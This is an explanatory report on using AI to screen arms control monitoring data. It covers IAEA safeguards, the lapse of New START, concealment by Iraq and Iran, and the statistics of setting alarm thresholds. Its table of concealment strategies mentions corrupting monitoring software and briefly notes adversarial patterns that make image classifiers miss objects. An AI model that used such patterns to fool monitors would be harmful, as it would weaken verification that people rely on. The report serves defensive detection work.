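# Detecting prohibited activity hidden in large volumes of monitoring data in AI-assisted arms control verification

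## What verification monitors and what AI does with the data

Arms control verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a state is complying with an agreement. For nuclear weapons and the materials used to make them, the evidence comes from instruments inside plants, cameras, seismometers, air filters, satellites, trade records and online posts. Nearly all of this data records permitted work or natural events. A state that breaks an agreement has an incentive to keep the traces too small or too ordinary to stand out. People cannot review everything, so software increasingly selects which images and records analysts see, and detecting a violation depends on that selection as well as on the sensors.

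### Two kinds of nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, distinguishes verification within states from verification between states. Within states, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. The main aim of these checks, called safeguards, is to detect in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, which is the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out (8 kg for plutonium). By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025).

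Under the usual agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies the declaration. A large gap in this system became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had run an undeclared weapons programme with such an agreement in force. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) treats this case as the turning point. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them ask about activities that a state may not have declared. By mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states had a protocol in force. The IAEA therefore has to account for a defined list of declared material and also search for undeclared material and activities, a task with no clear bounds. Satellite images, trade records and online material are useful mostly for that search.

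Verification between states covers limits on the weapons themselves, such as ceilings on how many a side may deploy or bans on testing them. It has no standard form. Panda cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as an example of extreme intrusiveness. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is at the other extreme and works entirely at a distance. The parties judge each other's compliance themselves, and much of their evidence comes from national technical means, which are their own satellites and other remote sensors. An intelligence service watching a missile base from orbit can see only what is visible from there, whereas the IAEA can put a camera inside a plant because the state has agreed to it.

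### The data streams

The basic method inside declared plants is accountancy. Inspectors count items, measure radiation from containers and send small samples to laboratories, then compare the results with the state's records. Where a plant handles more than one significant quantity in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA routinely evaluates the whole material balance statistically. Inspectors also swipe surfaces in and around plants, because the traces can reveal the level of uranium enrichment there.

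In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anybody has opened a container. These newest totals come from a video the agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For 2024 the IAEA counted slightly more field verifications, over 3,000, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location.

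Instruments have to cover the time between inspections. Unattended monitors measure continuously, and one of them, the On-Line Enrichment Monitor, was used in the checks on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. Many send their readings to headquarters or a regional office, which saves inspectors a trip and helps staff notice early when a device starts to fail. In Ukraine, remote systems have helped the agency keep track of material while the war has restricted inspectors' access.

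Surveillance cameras provide what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nothing has moved since the last check. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025. If each took one picture every ten minutes, together they would produce about 73 million pictures a year, almost all showing nothing of interest.

The test-ban network monitors the whole planet. The treaty provides for 321 stations, of which 170 are seismic and 80 measure radionuclides; the others record sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere. The seismic stations record ground waves, which come from earthquakes and mine blasts as well as from underground explosions. The radionuclide stations draw air through filters to detect radioactive particles, and some can also detect radioactive gas that has leaked from a test. None of these stations can select which events it records; a seismometer, for example,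 records every tremor strong enough to reach it.

Satellite images arrive in smaller numbers, but a single one can cover a large area. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025. Its suppliers include operators of satellites that revisit the same place at short intervals and of satellites that carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. Analysts can also pick images from a provider's online catalogue. The governments that run national technical means collect far more images and keep the details secret.

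Trade records and online material are the least orderly data stream. A purchase of specialised equipment, a technical paper or a job advertisement may provide information about a nuclear programme, and there is no natural limit to the number of such items. The IAEA is working to increase the number that are collected automatically, validated by an analyst and found to be relevant to safeguards. Collecting more items is easy, so the hard part is finding relevant ones.

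### From sensor to inspection

Software scores each sensor record for how closely it resembles a thing of interest, or how far it departs from the usual. A person reviews the records with high scores and looks for an innocent explanation in the state's declarations and other data. If the reviewer finds none, the agency asks the state for clarification, and if the answer does not settle the matter, it requests access for inspectors. When states verify each other's compliance directly, they handle such questions through diplomacy. New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission for this purpose. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's lead US negotiator, calls the commission an "all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

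AI is used mainly at the scoring step. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised software that reviews surveillance images with deep learning (many-layered neural networks that learn from examples) at seven facilities in Canada and had validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that inspectors spend substantially less time on review as a result. It also uses machine learning to collect and process open-source information, and automated document processing to help enter declarations that arrive on paper. It has installed a chatbot on its own premises, mostly for administrative work. People still make the judgement about each state. A group of staff evaluates all the information on that state, and committees review the group's reports. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* tells potential donors that the workload is rising while budgets stay tight, and this creates pressure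 to automate more.

When software screens monitoring records before people see them, its false alarms are easier to correct than its misses. If it passes on a harmless record, a person spends time reviewing it and then drops it. If it gives a low score to a real trace of a violation, nobody sees the record, and the error goes uncorrected unless another data stream happens to catch the same activity. An agency can count the false alarms but has no similar count of the misses.

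Verification depends just as much on access to the sites themselves, as Iran currently shows. In June 2025, after military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. IAEA (2025) reported that the agency had lost access to every safeguarded facility except the Bushehr power plant and was monitoring the others through commercial satellite images and open sources. Satellite images can show a truck outside a storage building but not how much uranium is inside. On 29 January 2026 the agency told Iran by letter that without declarations and access it could not conclude that all declared material remained in peaceful use, according to IAEA (2026). In June 2026 it still had no access beyond Bushehr. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint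 statement to the agency's board, points out that by then the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of high-enriched uranium.

### Alarms and errors

The terms used to judge such software are easiest to learn from an ordinary example. Suppose a bank checks for theft by giving every card payment a score from 0 to 100 and holding any payment that scores above 80. The 80 is the **threshold**, the score above which the system reports an observation as an alarm.

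Suppose thieves make 50 payments with stolen cards in one month, and a bank's software holds 45 of them. The software's **detection probability**, the chance of an alarm when a violation of a stated kind and size is present, is 90%. In the same month honest customers make 100,000 payments, and the software holds 1,000 of them. Its **false alarm probability**, the chance of an alarm when there is no violation, is 1%. The **base rate** is the share of all payments that thieves made, here about one in 2,000. The bank has to call 1,045 customers to find 45 thefts, and it would have to make more calls for each theft it found if thefts were rarer.

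If the bank lowers the threshold to 60, it will catch more thieves but annoy more customers. Raising it does the reverse. The bank needs better data or a better model to improve both figures at once.

The definition of detection probability includes the words "of a stated kind and size" because a system may detect some violations far more often than others. The same software might catch nearly every stolen card used to buy jewellery but hardly any used to buy coffee. A claim that a system detects 90% of violations therefore means very little unless the kind and size of violation are stated.

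Two methods are commonly used to produce the score. A **supervised classifier** is a model that learns from labelled examples. The bank trains it to distinguish honest payments from thousands of past payments that customers reported as theft. **Anomaly detection** needs no examples of theft. The software learns how a particular customer normally spends and flags departures, such as the purchase of three telephones in a foreign city on the card of someone who otherwise buys groceries in one town. The classifier will tend to miss kinds of theft that were absent from its training examples. Anomaly detection may catch them, but it will also flag the customer's first holiday abroad and miss a thief who shops the way the customer does.

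Verification has very few confirmed violations to learn from, whereas banks have many thefts. The violations also differ from one another, so a classifier for "violation" would have almost nothing to train on. Engineers can instead train classifiers to recognise ordinary objects, such as a fuel container or a truck, and leave a person or another program to decide whether the object should be there. The IAEA's object detection in camera images works this way.

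### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a US reply to Russia's offer to keep to its central limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. According to NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risks, each side could check the other's compliance through short-notice inspections, regular data exchanges and exhibitions of new weapon types, and neither was allowed to interfere with the other's national technical means. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and produced about 2,000 notifications a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026).

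Much of this had stopped earlier. The two sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in 2023 it ended the data exchange. *After New START* (2026) notes that US officials nevertheless reported that Russia stayed below the limits until the treaty expired. This suggests that satellites and other intelligence can track totals for a few years, though the officials could presumably still draw on knowledge from a decade of inspections, which becomes outdated over time.

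The expiry removed the legal basis for resuming inspections, the treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites, and the limits themselves. Monitors no longer have a ceiling to verify and can only estimate forces, mainly through national technical means. The European Leadership Network considers these effective for missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers, but finds that the ability to monitor deployed warheads is deteriorating without inspections. This matters because the quickest way for either side to expand is to put more warheads on missiles it already has, which changes little that a satellite can see. Analysts have also lost the notifications, which gave them a declared account to compare with each image. Software that looks for departures from normal activity works better with such a declared baseline.

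No replacement is in sight. Russia's offer would have kept the numerical limits "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, which also warns that funding cuts at the responsible US agencies have reduced the capacity to carry out a successor treaty. The federation's *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes "cooperative technical means", under which states would make it easier for each other to monitor their forces remotely. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but in December there were still no negotiations on limits in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

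## Anticipating how a violator could hide among the data

Designers of a monitoring system have to decide which kinds of concealment it must be able to detect. Iraq is the most instructive case because inspectors could compare what it had done with what monitors had noticed. After the 1991 Gulf War, they obtained equipment and records from a nuclear programme that had escaped safeguards for about a decade.

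### How Iraq's programme escaped safeguards

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the following year Iraq began secret work on enriching uranium. Davis and Kay (1992), who had both served on the inspection teams, put the program's cost at perhaps $5–10 billion and its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses a strong magnet to split a beam of uranium into its heavier and lighter forms. The main plant, at Tarmiya, had 8 separators running when the Gulf War began, and its main hall had room for 70. At full performance, the plant could have made 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

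IAEA inspectors were visiting Iraq twice a year during this time to inspect Tuwaitha, the declared research centre where Iraq was also developing its separators. The areas they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). They had no general mandate to search the other buildings. The agency could have called for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no member state had given it evidence that would justify one. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

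Those agencies missed the programme too. The United States had used electromagnetic separation in the 1940s and then abandoned it, so experts did not expect anybody to revive it. Any research laboratory could buy the parts without an export licence. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have aroused suspicion. Screening software that checks purchases one at a time would have passed each of them, and software trained to recognise the usual enrichment methods would have missed the programme for the same reason the experts did.

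The programme was discovered partly by luck. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of the building. In April 1991 Iraq submitted a declaration that omitted Tarmiya, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A defector soon described a huge electromagnetic project, and veterans of the American wartime programme studied inspectors' photographs of the plant. In July, after inspectors had photographed a convoy carrying the magnets, Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium. By the IAEA's count, uncovering and dismantling the whole programme took six years and more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites. The inspectors had legal powers far beyond those of ordinary safeguards.

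### What changed afterwards

In February 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and approved a proposal for states to submit the designs of new facilities earlier, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. North Korea was soon a test of other methods. American satellite pictures indicated that a two-storey building there had become one-storey, and swipe samples did not match North Korea's declaration, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

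The Model Additional Protocol followed in May 1997. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may decline the protocol but may not accept only some of its provisions, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*. States that accept it report on their manufacture and export of sensitive nuclear technology, and the agency can check the places that make or import that technology, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021).

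Wider access would have helped at Tuwaitha, where inspectors were already on the site. It would have helped less at Tarmiya, because Iraq had not declared the plant as nuclear and the IAEA would first have needed a reason to ask about it. The Additional Protocol also helps only where a state applies it. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that without the protocol the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

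### Seven strategies to plan for

Iraq used several kinds of concealment at once, and later cases add others. The table lists seven strategies, with the time and money each requires, because a monitor that cannot prevent a strategy may still be able to make it slower or more expensive.

| Strategy | Cost to the violator | Trace that remains | Detection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading activity over time | Long delay, with many inspections along the way | Small discrepancies that keep pointing the same way | Sequential tests that add up evidence |
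| Spreading activity over many places | Duplicate equipment, transport, more people who know | Shipments, shared staff, contamination at each site | Linking records across sites; swipe samples |
| Timing activity to coincide with noise | Waiting for a moment that the violator may not control | A weak signal mixed with the noise; preparations | Several types of sensor; unannounced inspections |
| Resembling permitted work | Building and running a credible cover | Power, materials or staff that do not fit the cover | Comparison with the declaration and with similar plants |
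| Creating decoys and false leads | Staff and equipment; lost credibility on exposure | Conflicts with earlier or independent records | Cross-checking; review time reserved for random samples |
| Corrupting data or software | An insider or technical access; a grave breach if found | Gaps, altered files, sources that disagree | Tamper-proofing, separate copies, tests with known inputs |
| Staying outside coverage | A separate supply chain, or open refusal of access | Construction, traffic, purchases, the refusal itself | Satellite search, informants, wider access rights |

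The first two strategies in the table are forms of **dilution**, keeping each trace so small or rare among ordinary data that no single observation stands out. Iraq secretly produced 6 g of plutonium at Tuwaitha and would have had to do so more than 1,300 times to reach a significant quantity. A violator who takes amounts this small gives up speed for secrecy. A sequential test takes advantage of the repetition by accumulating evidence as data arrive, and it can raise an alarm at any time.

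Iran's earlier nuclear work is the best-known case of activity spread over many places. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes four undeclared locations, including a small uranium-processing plant at Varamin and an open-air warehouse at Turquz-Abad that later held the plant's equipment. Iran cleaned up all four, but inspectors still found man-made uranium particles at three of them in 2019 and 2020, which at Varamin was 16 years after the clean-up (IAEA, 2025). The agency concluded that three of the four locations had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s (quoted in Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025).

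Iran disputes this and blames sabotage for the contamination. Particles can show that uranium was present but not who brought it, so the agency's case also depends on records of the equipment and containers that moved between the sites because the work was spread across them.

The standard worry about timing is that a violator will set off a nuclear test during an earthquake. The violator cannot control when an earthquake happens, so it would have to keep a device ready and wait. Iraq instead timed its activity around inspections. Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis dug up buried magnets and took them away immediately after the first inspection team left. Inspectors had given at least six hours' notice of each early visit, and Iraq frustrated every one. On 28 June 1991, inspectors arrived at a military compound unannounced. Guards refused them entry, but the inspectors caught the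 convoy of magnets leaving by the back.

Tarmiya also shows how a violator can make prohibited work resemble permitted work. Iraq said that the plant made electrical transformers, and it had neither air defences nor rows of fences around it. An image classifier trained to associate secret plants with heavy security would probably have given it a low score. The electricity supply revealed the deception, because the site had a 175 MW substation and far more identical electrical cabinets than Thorne and the other inspectors could reconcile with the declared use. Software can compare a plant with its stated purpose in this way only if somebody has recorded that purpose and knows what such a plant normally consumes.

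After the inspectors photographed the convoy, they asked Iraq to produce it. Iraq assembled a different set of trucks. The inspectors' photographs exposed the substitution, but documenting that the photographed items were not there took two days of a mission that lasted less than two weeks. Fabricated online material could now waste analysts' time in the same way, with far less effort from the violator. An agency can limit the damage by reserving some review time for randomly chosen records, so that false leads cannot take up all of it.

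A violator can corrupt the monitoring process before any data exist. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask. A state with such documents can prepare its answers and clean the rooms that inspectors are likely to check. Attacks on software are a newer concern. Researchers have designed patterns that cause an image classifier to overlook an object.

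Staying outside monitoring coverage is the hardest strategy for software to counter, because there may be no data to analyse. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the Israeli attacks began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The initial loss of access resulted from war, not deliberate concealment, but the effect on monitoring is the same. Early in 2026 commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to an Isfahan tunnel complex that had held highly enriched uranium. The IAEA cited the images when it requested access, which Iran did not grant.

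### Allison and Herzog's model

Iraq needed thousands of specialists, who could defect or attract attention. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may reduce that need by supplying expertise, while 3D printing and simulation shrink the visible size of a weapons programme. Detection is improving as well, through daily satellite images and automated analysis. They represent the race between the two with a Relative Advantage Index:

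RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a violator's capability to evade detection in year t, and D(t) is the world's capability to detect. Allison and Herzog set the 2025 values at 20 and 50, so the index, P(t) − D(t), starts at −30. A negative index means the monitor has the advantage.

They let concealment grow smoothly, because it draws on commercial products that companies keep improving for other reasons. It follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120:

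P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g is 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19, corresponding to capabilities that double every 36, 25 or 7 months. Detection grows in steps because governments have tended to pay for it after a crisis, as they did after Iraq. With the usual upgrades, detection gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, reaching 59. With a "moonshot" of large early investments, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, reaching 82.

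The index determines the probability of detecting a secret programme:

Detection probability = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(κ × RAI))

The constant κ is 0.4 with the usual upgrades and 0.6 with the moonshot. The first term sets a minimum probability of 10%, since a defector or an accident may always expose a programme. With κ at 0.4, the probability is 89% when the monitor leads the violator by 5 points, 55% when they are level and 21% when the monitor trails by 5. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. With the slowest growth and the usual upgrades, that happens after about 6.3 years.

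Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year to build a weapon in secret, equivalent to ten capable states that each have a 0.5% chance of trying each year. Multiplying this rate by the chance of a miss and summing over ten years gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−R), so an R of 0.17 means a 16% chance. In a second version, states notice when concealment has a large lead and try more often, up to four times the original rate.

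| Concealment doubles every | Usual upgrades | Moonshot | Usual upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

*Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years, from Allison and Herzog.*

They conclude that early investment in detection works well if concealment improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they expect more benefit from controls on the technology itself and from reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons.

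Allison and Herzog offer the index as an aid to reasoning, not as a prediction. Neither capability has a unit, so nobody can measure whether detection stands at 50. The ceilings they chose largely determine the bottom row of the table. Concealment can rise to 120 but detection only to 82, so fast growth guarantees the violator a long lead. Under their equations, the moonshot delays the crossover in that row only from about 1.1 years to 1.4.

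The reassuring figures in the top row depend on stopping the calculation at the end of year ten. Concealment has reached 80 by then, just below the monitor's 82, and would overtake it about four months later. One sensitivity result also looks wrong. The paper reports that raising the minimum detection probability from 10% to 15% halves the risk when growth is fastest, but its equation gives a reduction of about 6%.

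Two further assumptions need evidence from outside the model. The seven-month doubling time describes AI capabilities in 2025, but the ability to hide an enrichment plant may not rise at the same rate, because the plant still needs uranium, power and a building. The rate of attempts is checked partly against discovered secret programmes, which leaves out any that nobody found. The model also has no false alarm probability, so a designer cannot use it to choose a threshold. It is more useful for its argument that a moderate upgrade now can be worth more than a large one later if concealment improves continuously and detection improves only after a crisis.

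### Whether technology favours hiding or finding

Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives reasons to expect some advances to favour the monitor. Better remote sensing can detect smaller objects, track them more continuously and cost less. A state that once saw vehicles at a base only occasionally might learn that they come every Monday. States could then agree on limits they can check without entering each other's territory. Better concealment would instead make verification require more intrusive access.

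Vaynman notes that monitoring can expose military secrets, such as the location of a base, as well as violations. A state that fears exposing such secrets may refuse an agreement altogether, so more capable sensors could leave a monitor with better images but fewer inspections.

Stored data and lasting traces also help the monitor, because a violator has to hide from later analysts with better tools as well as from today's sensors. In Iran, inspectors first went to Turquz-Abad in 2019, but the IAEA traced containers there in satellite images going back to 2010. This was too late for timely detection, since the containers had gone by the time inspectors arrived, and the agency does not know where their contents are now.

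The balance also varies with the activity. Allison and Herzog note that making nuclear material usually requires large facilities or produces detectable emissions, whereas the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories. Centrifuge plants are an exception, since Davis and Kay considered 1,000 or more centrifuges, enough to supply several bombs a year, relatively easy to conceal. Better satellites and image analysis should therefore help most with large plants such as Tarmiya. For small ones, monitors will depend more on purchase records, access and informants. Even at Tarmiya, where aerial photographs were already available, a defector's account made it much easier to work out what the plant was for.

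## Setting alarm thresholds when violations are rare

Even when a sensor covers the right place, an agency has to pick out the violation from many records of permitted work. Its chance of doing so depends as much on the base rate of violations as on the quality of the software. When violations are rare, almost all of the alarms from even a very accurate detector can be false.

### One violation in a million image tiles

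Suppose an agency divides its satellite images into a million tiles, one of which shows a secret plant. Its classifier has a detection probability of 99% and a false alarm probability of 1%. The classifier will almost certainly flag the tile with the plant, but also about 10,000 of the other 999,999. An analyst who opens a flagged tile at random has about one chance in 10,100 of seeing the plant.

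The calculation is easier with odds. An alarm's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if there is a violation than if there is none. Here it is 99% divided by 1%, or 99.

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

If a detector catches 99% of violations and raises false alarms on 1% of permitted activity, an alarm changes the odds of a violation from 1 to 999,999 to about 1 to 10,100. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the false alarm probability would have to be about one in a million. Raising the detection probability from 99% to 100% would hardly change the odds, whereas halving the false alarm probability would double them. Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits its performance.

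An agency that requires many suspicious signs before raising an alarm can still get false alarms if its system checks enough indicators. Pollanen (2025) gives an example in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. A system compares a million innocent people with 1,000 indicators, and each person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given indicator. The chance that a person matches 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, so about 226 people would be flagged by chance.

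The same would apply to an agency that scored industrial sites on power use, purchases, traffic and hundreds of other indicators. If it doubled the number of indicators to 2,000 and left the threshold at 15, Pollanen's formula would give about 83,500 false alarms per million sites. Raising the threshold to 30 would reduce that to fewer than one. More data can help, but only if the agency also raises the threshold and a real violator matches enough of the new indicators to reach it. The formula also assumes that the indicators are independent, but a busy factory may match dozens of them for one innocent reason.

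### Adding a second check

A better way to reduce the 10,000 false alarms is to check each flagged tile against a different kind of evidence, such as a radar image of the same place. Suppose the radar check passes 95% of real plants and 1% of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. About 100 false alarms remain, and the plant has a 94% chance of passing both the classifier and the radar check. Another independent check of the same quality would leave about one false alarm and an 89% chance of keeping the plant. The order of the checks does not affect the final result, but it does affect the total cost, so it makes sense to run the cheapest check first, on all million tiles.

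If the agency replaces the radar check with another classifier that analyzes the same image, the two classifiers' false alarms may well be correlated, because a cement works that one mistakes for an enrichment plant may also fool the other. If each classifier alone has a false alarm probability of 1% and their false alarms have a correlation of ρ, the share of the first classifier's false alarms that pass the second is 0.01 + 0.99ρ. Of the 10,000 false alarms, 100 remain if there is no correlation, 1,090 if the correlation is 0.1, and 3,070 if it is 0.3.

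Measurements on language models suggest that correlations can be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, about 7,700 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain. Forecasting differs from classifying images, so the figure only suggests how large the effect could be.

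Polling many models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but correct models could be outvoted because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer.

Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing wrong answers at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. When one model graded others, it overstated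 the accuracy of the weaker ones because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. An agency that used a similar classifier to estimate its own classifier's false alarm probability would underestimate it for the same reason. The agency needs some cases where people have established the truth by other means. It also needs to allow for dependence between sources whenever it combines them, even if they come from different sensors.

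### Signals too weak to stand out singly

So far the violation has been one clear object, but a violator who uses dilution may instead leave a slight excess at many sites, too small to stand out at any one of them. Suppose an agency takes one reading at each of a million sites and expresses it in standard deviations above that site's usual level. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 1,350 readings will exceed 3 by chance. Now suppose that prohibited activity at 100 of the sites raises each of their readings by 3. About half of these will exceed 3, so the agency will see roughly 1,400 high readings instead of 1,350.

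The number of chance readings varies, with a standard deviation of about 37 (the square root of 1,350), so an excess of 50 is only 1.4 standard deviations and occurs fairly often by chance. Higher thresholds give a clearer result.

| Threshold | Expected from noise | Added by the 100 sites | Excess in standard deviations | Share of high readings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 50 | 1.4 | 1 in 28 |
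| 4 | 32 | 16 | 2.8 | 1 in 3 |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2 in 3 |

Raising the alarm threshold from 3 to 4.5 means missing most of the violating sites, but it removes nearly all the false alarms. An alarm is the strongest evidence of a violation when the threshold is well above the level that a typical violating site reaches, because false alarms become rare faster than true ones as the threshold rises.

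The best threshold depends on how many sites are involved and how strong each signal is, which the agency does not know in advance. If the agency tried several thresholds and reported the most striking result, false alarms would become more likely unless it allowed for the number of attempts. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, solve this with a statistic based on the statistician John Tukey's proposal to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Tukey gave the example of a young researcher who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

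For any threshold, let α be the share of pure noise that exceeds it and F the share of the n actual readings that do. The score at that threshold is

HC(α) = √n × (F − α) / √(α(1 − α))

This is the excess in standard deviations from the table. Tukey's researcher scores −0.43. The higher criticism statistic is the largest score over all thresholds in a chosen range, and the agency compares it with the largest scores that pure noise produces. Donoho and Jin (2014) simulated those noise scores in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. The statistic has to exceed about 3.3 to keep the false alarm probability at 5%, and about 4.0 to keep it at 1%. These figures apply to a version that ignores values of α below 1/n. Without that restriction, a single extreme reading can dominate the result, and the critical value for a false alarm probability of 0.1%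 rises from about 5 to more than 30.

At the threshold of 4.5, the programme of 100 sites produces an average score of 3.6. This is only slightly above the critical value of 3.3, so the test would miss the programme fairly often. A standard bell-curve table would make the result look much stronger than it is. When noise produces an average of 3.4 high readings, it produces ten or more in about one trial in 370, whereas the bell curve suggests about one in 6,000.

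### Knowing that violations exist without knowing where

In one of their simulations, Donoho and Jin raised 1,000 of a million readings by about 2 standard deviations. The higher criticism scores were clearly separate from those of pure noise. Above a threshold of 4 standard deviations, there would be about 32 readings from noise and about 25 from the affected sites, so the total would be 4.4 standard deviations higher than expected from noise alone. An agency with this result would have strong evidence of a widespread programme, but fewer than half of its 57 highest readings would come from sites in the programme. The other 975 or so sites in the programme would be below the threshold, among hundreds of thousands of innocent ones.

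Donoho and Jin describe the limit with two numbers. One is β, which gives the rarity of violations: their share among n readings is n^(−β). The other is r, which gives their strength: each raises its reading by √(2r ln n). When β is between ½ and 1, violations are too few to shift the overall average noticeably, and when r is below 1 they are too weak to exceed the highest noise readings. The detection boundary is the smallest r at which a test can work:

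r = β − ½, for β from ½ to ¾

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β from ¾ to 1

Above the boundary, the best test's false alarm and miss probabilities both approach zero as n grows. Below it, no test can do substantially better than guessing. Higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary and does not require the values of β or r.

Locating the violations requires a stronger signal. If the agency sets its threshold at the typical reading of a violating site, half of the readings from those sites exceed it, along with some that are only noise. In a large collection, the true detections outnumber these false alarms only when r is greater than β. The table applies both conditions to a million readings.

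| Violating sites | Shift needed to detect that some exist | Shift needed to tell many of them from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

*Theoretical limits in standard deviations.*

When the prohibited activity is at one site, detecting it and locating it are the same task. The two tasks differ more as the violator spreads the activity over more sites. Common procedures that judge readings one at a time, such as looking only at the maximum or limiting the share of false discoveries, do best against a few strong signals and have a higher detection boundary when β is below ¾.

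The boundary is too optimistic for real collections because it describes what happens as n grows without limit. At a shift of 2.1, only one or two of the 100 sites would exceed 4.3. Noise alone produces about nine readings above that level, so no agency could notice the difference. Donoho and Jin point out that the number of readings needed close to the boundary can become enormous. With 100 sites in a million, the shift must be about 3 before the test is more likely than not to raise an alarm.

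When an agency knows that violations exist but not where, a follow-up measurement can produce a list of likely sites. In the example of 100 violating sites with a shift of 3, about 1,400 readings exceeded 3. If the agency measures those 1,400 sites again with independent noise, about 25 violating sites and two innocent ones will read above 3 a second time. This works only if the activity is still going on and the violator has not noticed the extra attention.

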